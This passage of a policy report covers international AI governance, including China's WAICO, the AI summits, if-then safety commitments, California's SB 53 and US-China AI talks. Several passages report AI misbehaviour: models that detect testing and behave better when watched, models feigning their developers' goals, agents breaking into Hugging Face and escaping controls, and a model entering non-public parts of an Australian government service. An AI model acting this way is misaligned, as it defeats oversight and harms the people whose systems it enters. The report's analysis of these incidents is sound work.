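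This is a good argument against one agency for all of AI, but a weaker one against a narrow agency for the most capable models, which is closer to what OpenAI's founders had in mind. A few companies, mostly in two countries, build those models, so their development resembles a single industry much more than AI as a whole does. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), an earlier paper, left the question more open, concluding that many of the trade-offs depend on how well governments design the central body.

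Klein and Patrick acknowledged that a regime complex has drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions leave gaps and repeat each other's work, and it becomes hard to hold any government to account. Countries that dislike one forum can turn to a friendlier one, or found their own and weaken the original. Klein and Patrick expected this especially from rivals like the United States and China.

Their remedies are modest. They want countries to agree early on shared principles, and to include rivals in some talks, as Britain did when it invited China to the 2023 summit. But they observe that governments had already agreed on words like "trustworthy" and "human-centered" while regulating AI in very different ways, so more agreement of that kind would fill few gaps.

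The forecast was safe, because almost any outcome short of a world agency would count as a regime complex. The paper's list of four functions that the institutions should together cover is more useful, because anyone can check whether they do.

### Who covers what in late 2026

| Function | Main bodies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific understanding | UN Scientific Panel; International AI Safety Report | Overlapping work and people |
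| Setting standards and aligning rules | OECD and UNESCO principles; the standards organizations ISO and IEC; Council of Europe convention; WAICO, once it operates | Many voluntary texts, little binding law |
| Sharing the benefits | A UN "Group of Friends" led by China and Zambia; WAICO, once it operates | Heavy dependence on China |
| Collective security | AI summits; network of AI safety institutes; UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No binding limits, and little American interest in the summits' original subject |

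The duplication is worst in standards and rules. The only treaty in that row, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains that the convention creates legal obligations for states that ratify it. But according to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), no state had ratified the convention by August 2026.

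The largest gap is in security. Military AI is outside the UN panel's mandate, and WAICO's founding agreement limits the organization to civilian uses. The two newest institutions therefore omit one of the subjects Klein and Patrick most wanted covered. General Assembly resolutions address military AI but are not binding.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends expanding the distributed system instead of consolidating it. Expansion could help with standards, where poorer countries need better access to the existing bodies. It would do less for military AI, because the powers with the most advanced weapons have little interest in discussing them in any forum.

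### The summits and the UN Global Dialogue

For a while, the AI summits were the closest thing to a forum for frontier AI. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed turning these improvised meetings into a lasting institution. It appeared in January 2025, after the British and South Korean summits and a few weeks before the one in Paris. Its thirty authors include Singer, Sheehan, Bengio, Xue Lan and two Google DeepMind employees. According to the memo, not every author agreed with every recommendation, so it is poor evidence of what Singer or Sheehan thinks about any particular one.

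The plan had these main parts:

- **Subject.** The summits would stay focused on the most capable AI systems, because no other forum specialized in them.
- **Participants.** A core group of leading AI countries, joined by the main companies, would handle the risks of those systems. A wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.
- **Calendar.** Leaders would meet every year. Ministers and technical experts would meet in between to check on earlier promises.
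- **Staff.** A small team would stay on from summit to summit, alongside people appointed by the host.
- **Hosts.** Core countries would bid to host, and the group would choose two years ahead.

A regular calendar of summits gave companies deadlines. In Seoul, they had promised to have their plans for managing risk ready to present at the Paris summit. But Velasco and colleagues worried that later hosts would know less about advanced AI than the early ones, and that the summits would lose focus as other forums multiplied. Paris had already added sessions on work, innovation and culture.

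The United States was a bigger problem than the hosts. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance made clear that the American priority was to win the AI race and that concern about safety got in the way, as Basu (2026) recounts in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*. A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the United States wanted the world to use American AI, including the chips it runs on. The summits still took place every year, but the country with the most advanced models no longer shared the focus that the memo considered essential, and a permanent secretariat could not have changed that.

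The proposed core group would also have limited most of the world's governments to attending meetings, because only its members could host them and set the agenda on advanced AI. Countries would qualify through strengths such as advanced AI capabilities, leading companies, expert talent or developed regulation. This arrangement makes sense for negotiating safeguards on models that few countries can build, but it gives the other governments, which the technology also affects, a good reason to look for another forum.

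The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all of them. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, in the same resolution that set the Scientific Panel's terms, and the panel's reports feed into it. Its first session opened in Geneva on July 6, 2026, according to the United Nations' *AI explained*, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and Magliveras points out that it cannot produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Governments that mainly want trained engineers or cheaper computing power will not get them from the Dialogue.

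### From Xi's initiative to a treaty

China had been preparing a different proposal since October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. The initiative stressed human control of AI and national sovereignty, and it treated AI as a public good that should reach poorer countries under UN auspices. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces WAICO to the principles of sovereignty and AI as a public good.

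In 2024, the General Assembly by consensus adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also lead the Group of Friends, which brings together eighty countries and UN entities and runs seminars on building AI skills.

Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point action plan in Shanghai in July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) again describes AI as an international public good and names the UN as the "main channel" for governing it. It covers safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. Li also proposed WAICO at the event but gave few details.

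Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, wrote his essay on this diplomacy for Carnegie's Digital Democracy Network, a group of mostly outside contributors. He argues that China used to gain influence mainly by selling equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition, and is now also trying to rewrite norms and institutions. In his view, Beijing learned from the internet, where for decades it had to accept arrangements the United States had shaped. He expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with its partners before taking them to the UN.

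That forecast is plausible and easy to check, though groups of countries coordinate at the UN all the time. Basu's claim that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN is less convincing, since he supports it mainly by describing China's participation there. China could also favor the UN simply because developing countries have most of the votes.

In his May 21, 2026 essay, Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. This was fair at the time, because no country had formally announced that it would join WAICO, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. But eight weeks after the essay appeared, 28 governments signed WAICO's founding agreement alongside China.

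### What WAICO is, so far

The signing took place in Shanghai on July 16, with Guterres present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa were among the first 29 members. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026).

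By SESEC's count in August, the 37 members were 16 countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. A Chinese estimate puts their combined population at nearly half the world's, though China accounts for a large part of that. The list did not include India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico, the United States, Canada or any European Union country.

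On November 9, a Chinese spokesman said WAICO had 38 founding members and was still being set up, Xinhua reported. China's legislature had ratified the agreement three days earlier, according to Beijing Daily, making China the first country to do so. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. Its main provisions are these:

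- **Work.** WAICO matches members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them. It also helps them build skills, coordinates their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and supports open-source development.
- **Decisions.** A Council of member states decides by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided two-thirds of all members attend. A secretariat carries out the decisions.
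- **Money.** Members pay according to a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union. With the Council's approval, WAICO can also take money from other governments, companies and individuals.
- **Membership.** Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

The listed functions include no power to inspect companies or punish members. CCTV, China's state broadcaster, assured prospective members that joining would not unnecessarily limit their AI development or stop them from working with others. Magliveras thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles one day, but governments that joined on those assurances would have reason to resist them.

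China has one vote, and Magliveras mentions no veto. If all 38 signatories ratify and attend, 26 votes will be enough to pass a decision, so China could be outvoted. But the Council still has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, and the first few countries to ratify could do this in the opening months, before most signatories have a vote.

### Chinese rules or a seat for excluded countries?

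In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk argue that Chinese rules treat the party's political security as part of AI safety. CAICT's safety benchmark, for example, includes questions on territorial sovereignty. If other governments adopt such rules, Chinese companies will already comply, while American companies will face extra costs and awkward political choices. Wong and Fedasiuk concede that much of China's AI diplomacy may be for show, but they think Beijing gains from it anyway. They want the United States to take part in multilateral bodies and shape the outcome.

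They wrote before the signing, so their evidence concerns China's domestic rules and earlier diplomacy. They now have a better argument, because the agreement makes coordinating governance rules and technical standards one of WAICO's official tasks. A summary by the RCC (2026), a regional communications body that includes Russia, lists harmonizing standards first among WAICO's functions. CCTV also reported that WAICO would help members pursue "AI+", a name borrowed from China's domestic campaign, in ways suited to their own conditions.

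The other reading is that WAICO gives a voice to countries that Western forums left out. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He was a guest at the opening ceremony and likely to be polite about the host's project, so the limited membership of other initiatives is better evidence that countries were left out. To join the Global Partnership on AI, an older international initiative, a country had to endorse the OECD's AI principles. The network of safety institutes started small, and the proposed core group for the summits would have been deliberately selective.

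CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, carried a commentary defending WAICO on the grounds that three economies produce more than three-quarters of AI patents. China is surely one of the three, and only the United States has more AI computing power, so it is odd for China to speak for excluded countries. But unlike a group made up only of poor countries, China has something to offer them.

Much of what is known about WAICO fits both readings:

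| Feature | As a bid to set rules | As an opening for excluded countries |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates technical standards | Chinese standards spread to the members | Small countries help write standards they would otherwise just receive |
| Supports open-source AI | Members come to depend on Chinese models, which lead the field | Members get capable models they can adapt and run themselves |
| Trains officials and engineers | Officials learn China's way of regulating | Countries can judge AI products for themselves |
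| Pledges to support the UN | China arrives there with a bloc of votes | Members arrive better prepared |

The list of members is more useful for telling the two apart. Belarus, Cuba and Russia would probably join most things Beijing proposed against Washington's wishes, but Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya have other options. Kenya, for example, was a founding member of the American-led network of safety institutes. Such countries seem to be joining several groups rather than choosing a side, as Basu expected developing countries to do. He also notes that governments around the world tightened controls on online content mostly for domestic reasons and were not simply copying China. This weakens the fear that seminars in Shanghai will lead to censorship laws in countries like Kenya.

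Technical standards could spread with less notice than laws. An official who needs a safety test for chatbots but has no laboratory to design one may well use whatever WAICO provides. If WAICO provides a translation of TC260's questions on political content, Wong and Fedasiuk will have been right, even if the official's government joined only for the training. Their argument would be weaker if the Council adopted tests from several countries, or if a group of members outvoted China on a standard it wanted.

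Magliveras doubts that the EU will ever join, because it already has binding AI rules. That can't be the whole reason, since China has them too. A European government would more likely stay out because it distrusts the host. Every government that stays out for that reason leaves China with more influence over the members.

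## Rules for the most capable models: open release, if-then commitments and the California report

Unlike WAICO and the UN's bodies, which can advise and coordinate, national and state governments can make a company test a model before releasing it. Between July 2024 and June 2025, people at Carnegie worked on what such rules might require, contributing to a paper on open models, two papers on if-then commitments (promises tied to dangerous abilities), and a report for the state of California.

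### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run, study and change the model. Some developers publish their weights and others keep them private, and by 2023 people working on AI policy were divided over this choice. Supporters of open release wanted more research and competition, and feared that a few companies would control the technology. Opponents pointed out that a developer can't take back published weights, and that users can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

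Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) reported in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that this ideological conflict was receding. Carnegie had gathered experts with a wide range of views, and more than a dozen people signed the paper. They included Deep Ganguli of Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models in full. Lawrence Lessig, who co-founded Creative Commons to make sharing easier, and Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, also signed. Cuéllar and Sheehan took part too.

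They agreed that the debate should move beyond a choice between open and closed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the wide range of options with four models. EleutherAI released Pythia completely. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.3. OpenAI let customers use GPT-4 only through its own servers, and Google did not release Gopher. A rule could treat each of these differently.

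The participants agreed on how to argue, but left the hardest decisions open: how much danger justifies keeping weights private, how to measure that danger, and who decides. Carnegie also chose the participants, and people who accept an invitation to look for common ground are more likely to find some. Later evidence is mixed. Many of those who commented on a draft of the California report in 2025 saw both benefits and risks in openness. But *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) still argued against the same two-way choice, which suggests that some people had not given it up.

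People who agree that openness is a matter of degree can still disagree about whether to release a particular model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. Suppose a new model explains laboratory methods slightly better than a textbook, and its developer can't show that its safeguards would survive release. The small marginal risk favors publishing the weights, but the lack of evidence that the safeguards would hold favors keeping them private.

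### From an ability to a safeguard

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at Carnegie, proposed a way to make such disputes more specific. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model shows a named dangerous ability, then named safeguards must be in place before work goes on. He calls the ability a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons:

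1. **Name the ability.** The model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
2. **Imagine the ideal test.** Researchers would give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources such as textbooks, then see how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run this test, because it would involve making weapons.
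3. **Find substitutes.** Novices could attempt similar but harmless laboratory tasks. In another study, a human expert could advise them by text message, to show where expert help matters most. The cheapest tests just ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.
4. **Leave a margin.** Since the practical tests are easier than the real task, the developer acts when they suggest that the ability is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived.
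5. **Apply the safeguards.** The developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. It must also store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.
6. **Check the safeguards.** A dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to trick the model into helping. Security specialists compare the storage with published guidelines.

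A developer that can't manage the fifth step should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

In the example, an open model with this ability would fail the fifth step because, with current methods, anyone who has the weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. Karnofsky does not propose a general ban on open release, because open models have large benefits and some risks may justify better security but not the loss of those benefits.

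The main political attraction of if-then commitments is that people can support them without agreeing on when models will become dangerous. Developers add safeguards when tests show that a model is dangerous, which could be as soon as next year. If that never happens, they only have to run the tests. But supporters have to accept the tests, and people who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about what a borderline result means.

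In December 2024, Karnofsky (2024) suggested six tripwires in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: helping a novice make a known weapon, and helping a modestly funded state program match the best experts. Two concern cyberattacks. The other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research itself. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He considered the case for the cyber tripwires weaker than for some of the others, and offered the whole list as a starting point for debate.

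### Do the tests keep up?

Easy tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not that it has one. A model that can't answer questions about viruses won't be able to guide someone through making one, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. Karnofsky expected this problem and proposed "limit evals", the hardest practical tests, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If a model passed, its developer should assume that it might well have the dangerous ability.

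In September 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the best models did not seem close to the weapons tripwire. The following April, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. New evidence also suggested that models can often detect when they are being tested, so they might behave better in tests than in use.

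Anthropic's decision is the best evidence that if-then commitments can work. The company accepted the burden of acting once its tests could no longer show that the model was safe, even though they had not shown that it was dangerous. But the decision depended heavily on the company's judgment, and a developer in more of a hurry could have treated the same uncertain result as a pass.

### Can a company bind itself?

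Karnofsky had personal reasons to want the idea to succeed. In both papers he disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI. He had also helped the testing group METR develop the idea in 2023, and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. In early 2025, he joined Anthropic. These ties are relevant when he presents the voluntary policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the beginnings of a regulatory system. On the main question, though, he argued against the companies' narrow interest. He thought voluntary promises would not stop them from racing toward large profits, and that regulators should be stricter with AI developers than the developers would be with themselves.

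A voluntary promise is weak because the company can change it. Karnofsky recommended "escape clauses", which let a developer drop its commitments if a rival without any is about to build a more capable model. He reasoned that if only careful companies were bound, careless ones could take the lead. But every developer has rivals, and each can decide for itself that one of them is careless enough to justify using the clause.

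The frameworks have since moved in this direction. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion, the subject of one of Karnofsky's six tripwires, from the categories it tracks under that policy. Anthropic had committed in its early policy to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, it dropped that commitment for itself and turned many of the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

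Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends early, imperfect frameworks by comparing them to AI products, which companies release and then improve. This is a good defense of rough tests, since people learn to design better tests by using them, and a company may learn something about its model by revising them. The defense is weaker for changeable promises, since a company may revise a promise simply because it was expensive to keep.

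A post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, makes a harsher objection. It describes tripwires that someone might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development continued, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. The argument is unfair to Karnofsky in one respect, because he wanted tripwires tied to very large damage, and a model that deceives researchers in an experiment has not shown that it can cause damage on that scale. But companies can make the same reply whenever a model reaches a tripwire, by arguing that the tripwire was badly placed.

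### What California asked for

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, what to do instead. The Governor of California (2025) presented their report in June 2025 as the work of experts he had convened.

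Carnegie lists the California report (Bommasani et al.) on its website, but it is not a Carnegie publication. Cuéllar was one of its three leaders and Singer one of its two lead writers, but most of the other contributors were from Stanford and Berkeley. All of them worked in a personal capacity, and the report does not represent their institutions' positions. It takes no position on any particular bill.

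The California report begins its argument with how little AI developers disclose. An index of major developers' openness in 2024 gave them average scores of 31 percent for explaining how they reduce risks and 15 percent for reporting how people use their models. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with tobacco and oil, where companies' own research pointed to harms that the public learned about much later. Under their motto, "trust but verify," developers would describe their own systems, which they know best, and others would check those descriptions.

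Several people who commented on the draft disliked the comparison with tobacco companies, because AI companies already publish safety reports and tobacco companies did not. The writers had said they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives. The comparison is useful even if AI companies are sincere, since a sincere company can also misjudge its own product, and outsiders can't correct a mistake they can't see.

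Disclosure alone would not be enough, because developers can report only what they know. Outside testers are more numerous and more varied than any company's staff, and they don't depend on the company for their income. But many companies' terms of service forbid this kind of research, and a tester who finds a flaw risks losing access or being sued. The California report therefore favors a "safe harbor", legal protection for good-faith testing like that which security researchers have. It also supports protection for whistleblowers, including those who report a danger that breaks no law.

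For harms that appear after release, the California report recommends a reporting system like the one for aviation accidents. Developers would have to report serious incidents, while users could choose to. The list of reportable events should start short, so that important incident reports don't get lost, and officials should expand it as they learn. The California report acknowledges that even mandatory systems miss a lot, as vaccine reaction reporting has shown, and that somebody has to pay for staff to read the incident reports.

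### What entered SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a little over three months after the report appeared. The Senate had given its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An official analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) is more precise in saying that the law adopts "key elements" of it:

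| Subject | California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish risks, safeguards and test results | Large developers publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments |
| Training data and use of models | Publish more about both | Not covered |
| Outside assessment | Encourage it and protect independent testers | Developers describe how they use outside assessors; no required audits and no safe harbor |
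| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors and dangers that break no law | Covers staff responsible for critical safety risks, including reports of serious dangers that break no law; contractors excluded |
| Incidents | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Who is covered | Don't rely on computing power alone; avoid ordinary measures of company size | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |

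The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million. To satisfy opponents, legislators had lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. These changes removed much of the verification from the "trust but verify" approach and left the rest mostly intact.

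SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach to China's chatbot rules, in which TC260 tells developers what to test and what score they need. California sets no test or passing score, but a large developer must say which abilities it would consider dangerous and what it would do about them, and then do it. The law thus makes if-then commitments enforceable, though each company writes its own. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Karnofsky had imagined regulation after perhaps two years of testing and auditing. It came after one, before there were settled standards for a legislature to copy.

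The revenue test is the strangest part of SB 53's scope, because Bommasani and colleagues had advised against ordinary measures of company size, giving DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. Under the law, a developer with a very powerful model but little revenue has to publish only basic facts, such as release date and intended uses, though it must still report incidents. This protects startups, but a pathogen designed with a startup's model would be just as dangerous. The state's technology department must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

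The incident rules have a similar gap, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under this law to report the break-in, which the UN's scientists considered worth an urgent brief. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, but California will hear about few AI near misses unless companies volunteer the information.

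Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call the law, SB 53, a blueprint for "evidence-generating" transparency. The description is fair, though Singer was partly judging the result of his own advice. SB 53 will produce the first public record of what companies promised and when they changed those promises. Whether the law makes any model safer depends on how customers, journalists and legislators use that record.

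### Where China comes in

All three works mainly use the safety framing. They treat accidents and misuse involving the most capable models as dangerous whoever builds them, and none makes staying ahead of China its goal.

In Karnofsky's papers, states appear mostly as thieves and attackers. A government that stole a model's weights could catch up quickly and might take fewer precautions, so he wants security strong enough to stop foreign intelligence services. He worries most about rivalry over automated AI research, where a lead of a few months could grow into a large advantage and the race could even lead to violent conflict. He concludes that governments need oversight and international coordination before anyone automates AI research, though someone who adopts the geopolitical framing could accept the same premises and conclude that the United States must do it first.

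The California report argues that safety helps American companies compete. It claims that American products have sold well abroad partly because they were good and safe, and that a serious failure would damage the reputation of American AI while countries are choosing whose systems to adopt. This argument first appeared after the March draft, as Washington was turning away from safety, so it may be meant partly for readers whom the other arguments would not persuade. The argument is plausible for hospitals and banks, but a developer in Nairobi choosing a free Chinese model over an expensive American one may care more about price.

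Competition is hardest to exclude from decisions about open release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is available to anyone, and American companies' promises do not apply to it. If a Chinese developer published a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, an American company that kept a similar model private would prevent very little harm. Under the test of marginal risk, the American company might be free to publish its own. The domestic commitments that Chinese developers signed in 2024 contain no thresholds, so they do not specify when a developer must keep its weights private.

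## US-China talks and calls to slow frontier AI

Neither the US nor China can do much to regulate the other's AI companies, so the two governments have to deal with each other directly. They held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

The Geneva talks achieved very little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says this was because the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also attribute the lack of progress to the delegations, and advise each government to pair senior officials with real technical experts next time.

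Sending better-chosen delegates would fix only half of the problem Singer describes. If Beijing came to Geneva to get chips, Chinese engineers would probably have asked for them too. Singer's account is also an American one, and a Chinese delegate might remember Geneva as the meeting where the Americans refused to discuss the policy that was hurting China most.

Despite that failure, Xi and Biden reached a narrower agreement later in 2024 that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons. According to CNAS (2026), even that took a year of "grinding diplomacy". When Donald Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese side raised AI as an area for cooperation, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

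### Why 2026 looked better than 2024

Singer published his article on May 13, 2026, the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing. American models had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. He also thought China had changed since Geneva. The Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Singer believed the two sides could now have a conversation that had been impossible two years earlier, because both recognized the danger.

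The Shanghai tests provide good evidence about Chinese scientists but little about Chinese diplomats, who were the difficulty in Geneva. Singer's argument holds only if the scientists' concern has reached the people who write the negotiating instructions, and analysts of CnAISDA disagree about whether it has.

Singer wanted a narrow agenda, starting with how to test models for extreme risks. The two sides could compare ways of organizing red teams, but they should not explain how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge they feed into them. He wanted the US government to work closely with frontier developers, who know best which details are too sensitive to share, while remembering that companies have their own interests. He ruled out any "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

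MacCarthy and Schonander would similarly limit the talks to cyberattacks, help with weapons and unreliable AI systems, and would exclude open-source policy. That makes agreement easier but leaves out a large part of the danger from Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Better tests would help its developer notice this before release, but they would not settle what the developer should do next, which is the question of open-source policy.

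*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), published in July after the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue, proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would keep competing and would reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Sheehan thinks the talks could help both sides get better at safety and show each what the other was doing. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

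Sheehan doesn't think talks require trust. If Chinese officials say that they take a certain risk "very seriously" and are testing for it, the Americans can't rely on that, but in a long technical conversation they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about the problem. Without such contact, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume the worst about the other side and race harder. This is persuasive, but the conversation could also go badly, because a delegation that plainly hasn't thought about a risk will confirm the other side's fears. Sheehan would presumably reply that it is still better to know this.

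He also thinks the United States can learn from Chinese regulation, though he would not copy its political content. He says the regulation has not dramatically slowed innovation.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists AI among the subjects the leaders only "lightly" discussed at the Beijing summit. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, saying the meeting helped move AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments.

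Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held the first session in New York on September 20, discussing AI while they were there for trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". Sheehan had written in July that the dialogue must not become a place to bargain over chips, but the officials handling it were also bargaining over trade.

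Xi visited Washington later that week, and on September 26 both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and a channel between the governments for AI incidents.

The United States and China use different names for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use that term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text still uses "AI". The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to check each American announcement against the Chinese version.

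Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The memorandum is separate from the AI channel.

In a November 10 speech, Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and how humans keep control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had not listed these subjects. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

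On November 20, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, because it would allow a general to order an attack and let software choose every target. Without a text, nobody outside the two governments can know which version Xi accepted, or whether he thinks he accepted either.

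| Subject | Stated by both governments | Stated only by the American side | Missing from public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | It exists, covers risks and benefits, and was due to meet again in November | It should cover testing before release and human control | A date for the November round, as of November 17 |
| Incident channel | They will set one up | Either government should quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models | Who staffs it, what counts as an incident, what happens after a warning |
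| Nuclear weapons | Humans make the final decision (2024) | | |
| Other military uses | | Humans must be involved (two versions) | An agreed text |
| "Joint guardrails" | | Trump says they will have some | What they are |

In most of the agreement, the two sides therefore promise to meet and to set up a way to call each other. That is more than the Geneva talks produced, but the agreement does not limit what anyone can build.

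### When would anyone use the channel?

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but AI incidents are harder for governments to confirm than missile launches were. They begin inside companies, and people can disagree about whether one has happened at all. Cold War warning systems sometimes gave false alarms, but each government controlled its own missiles and could say whether it had launched any.

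EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes an incident that could have tested the arrangement. During an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

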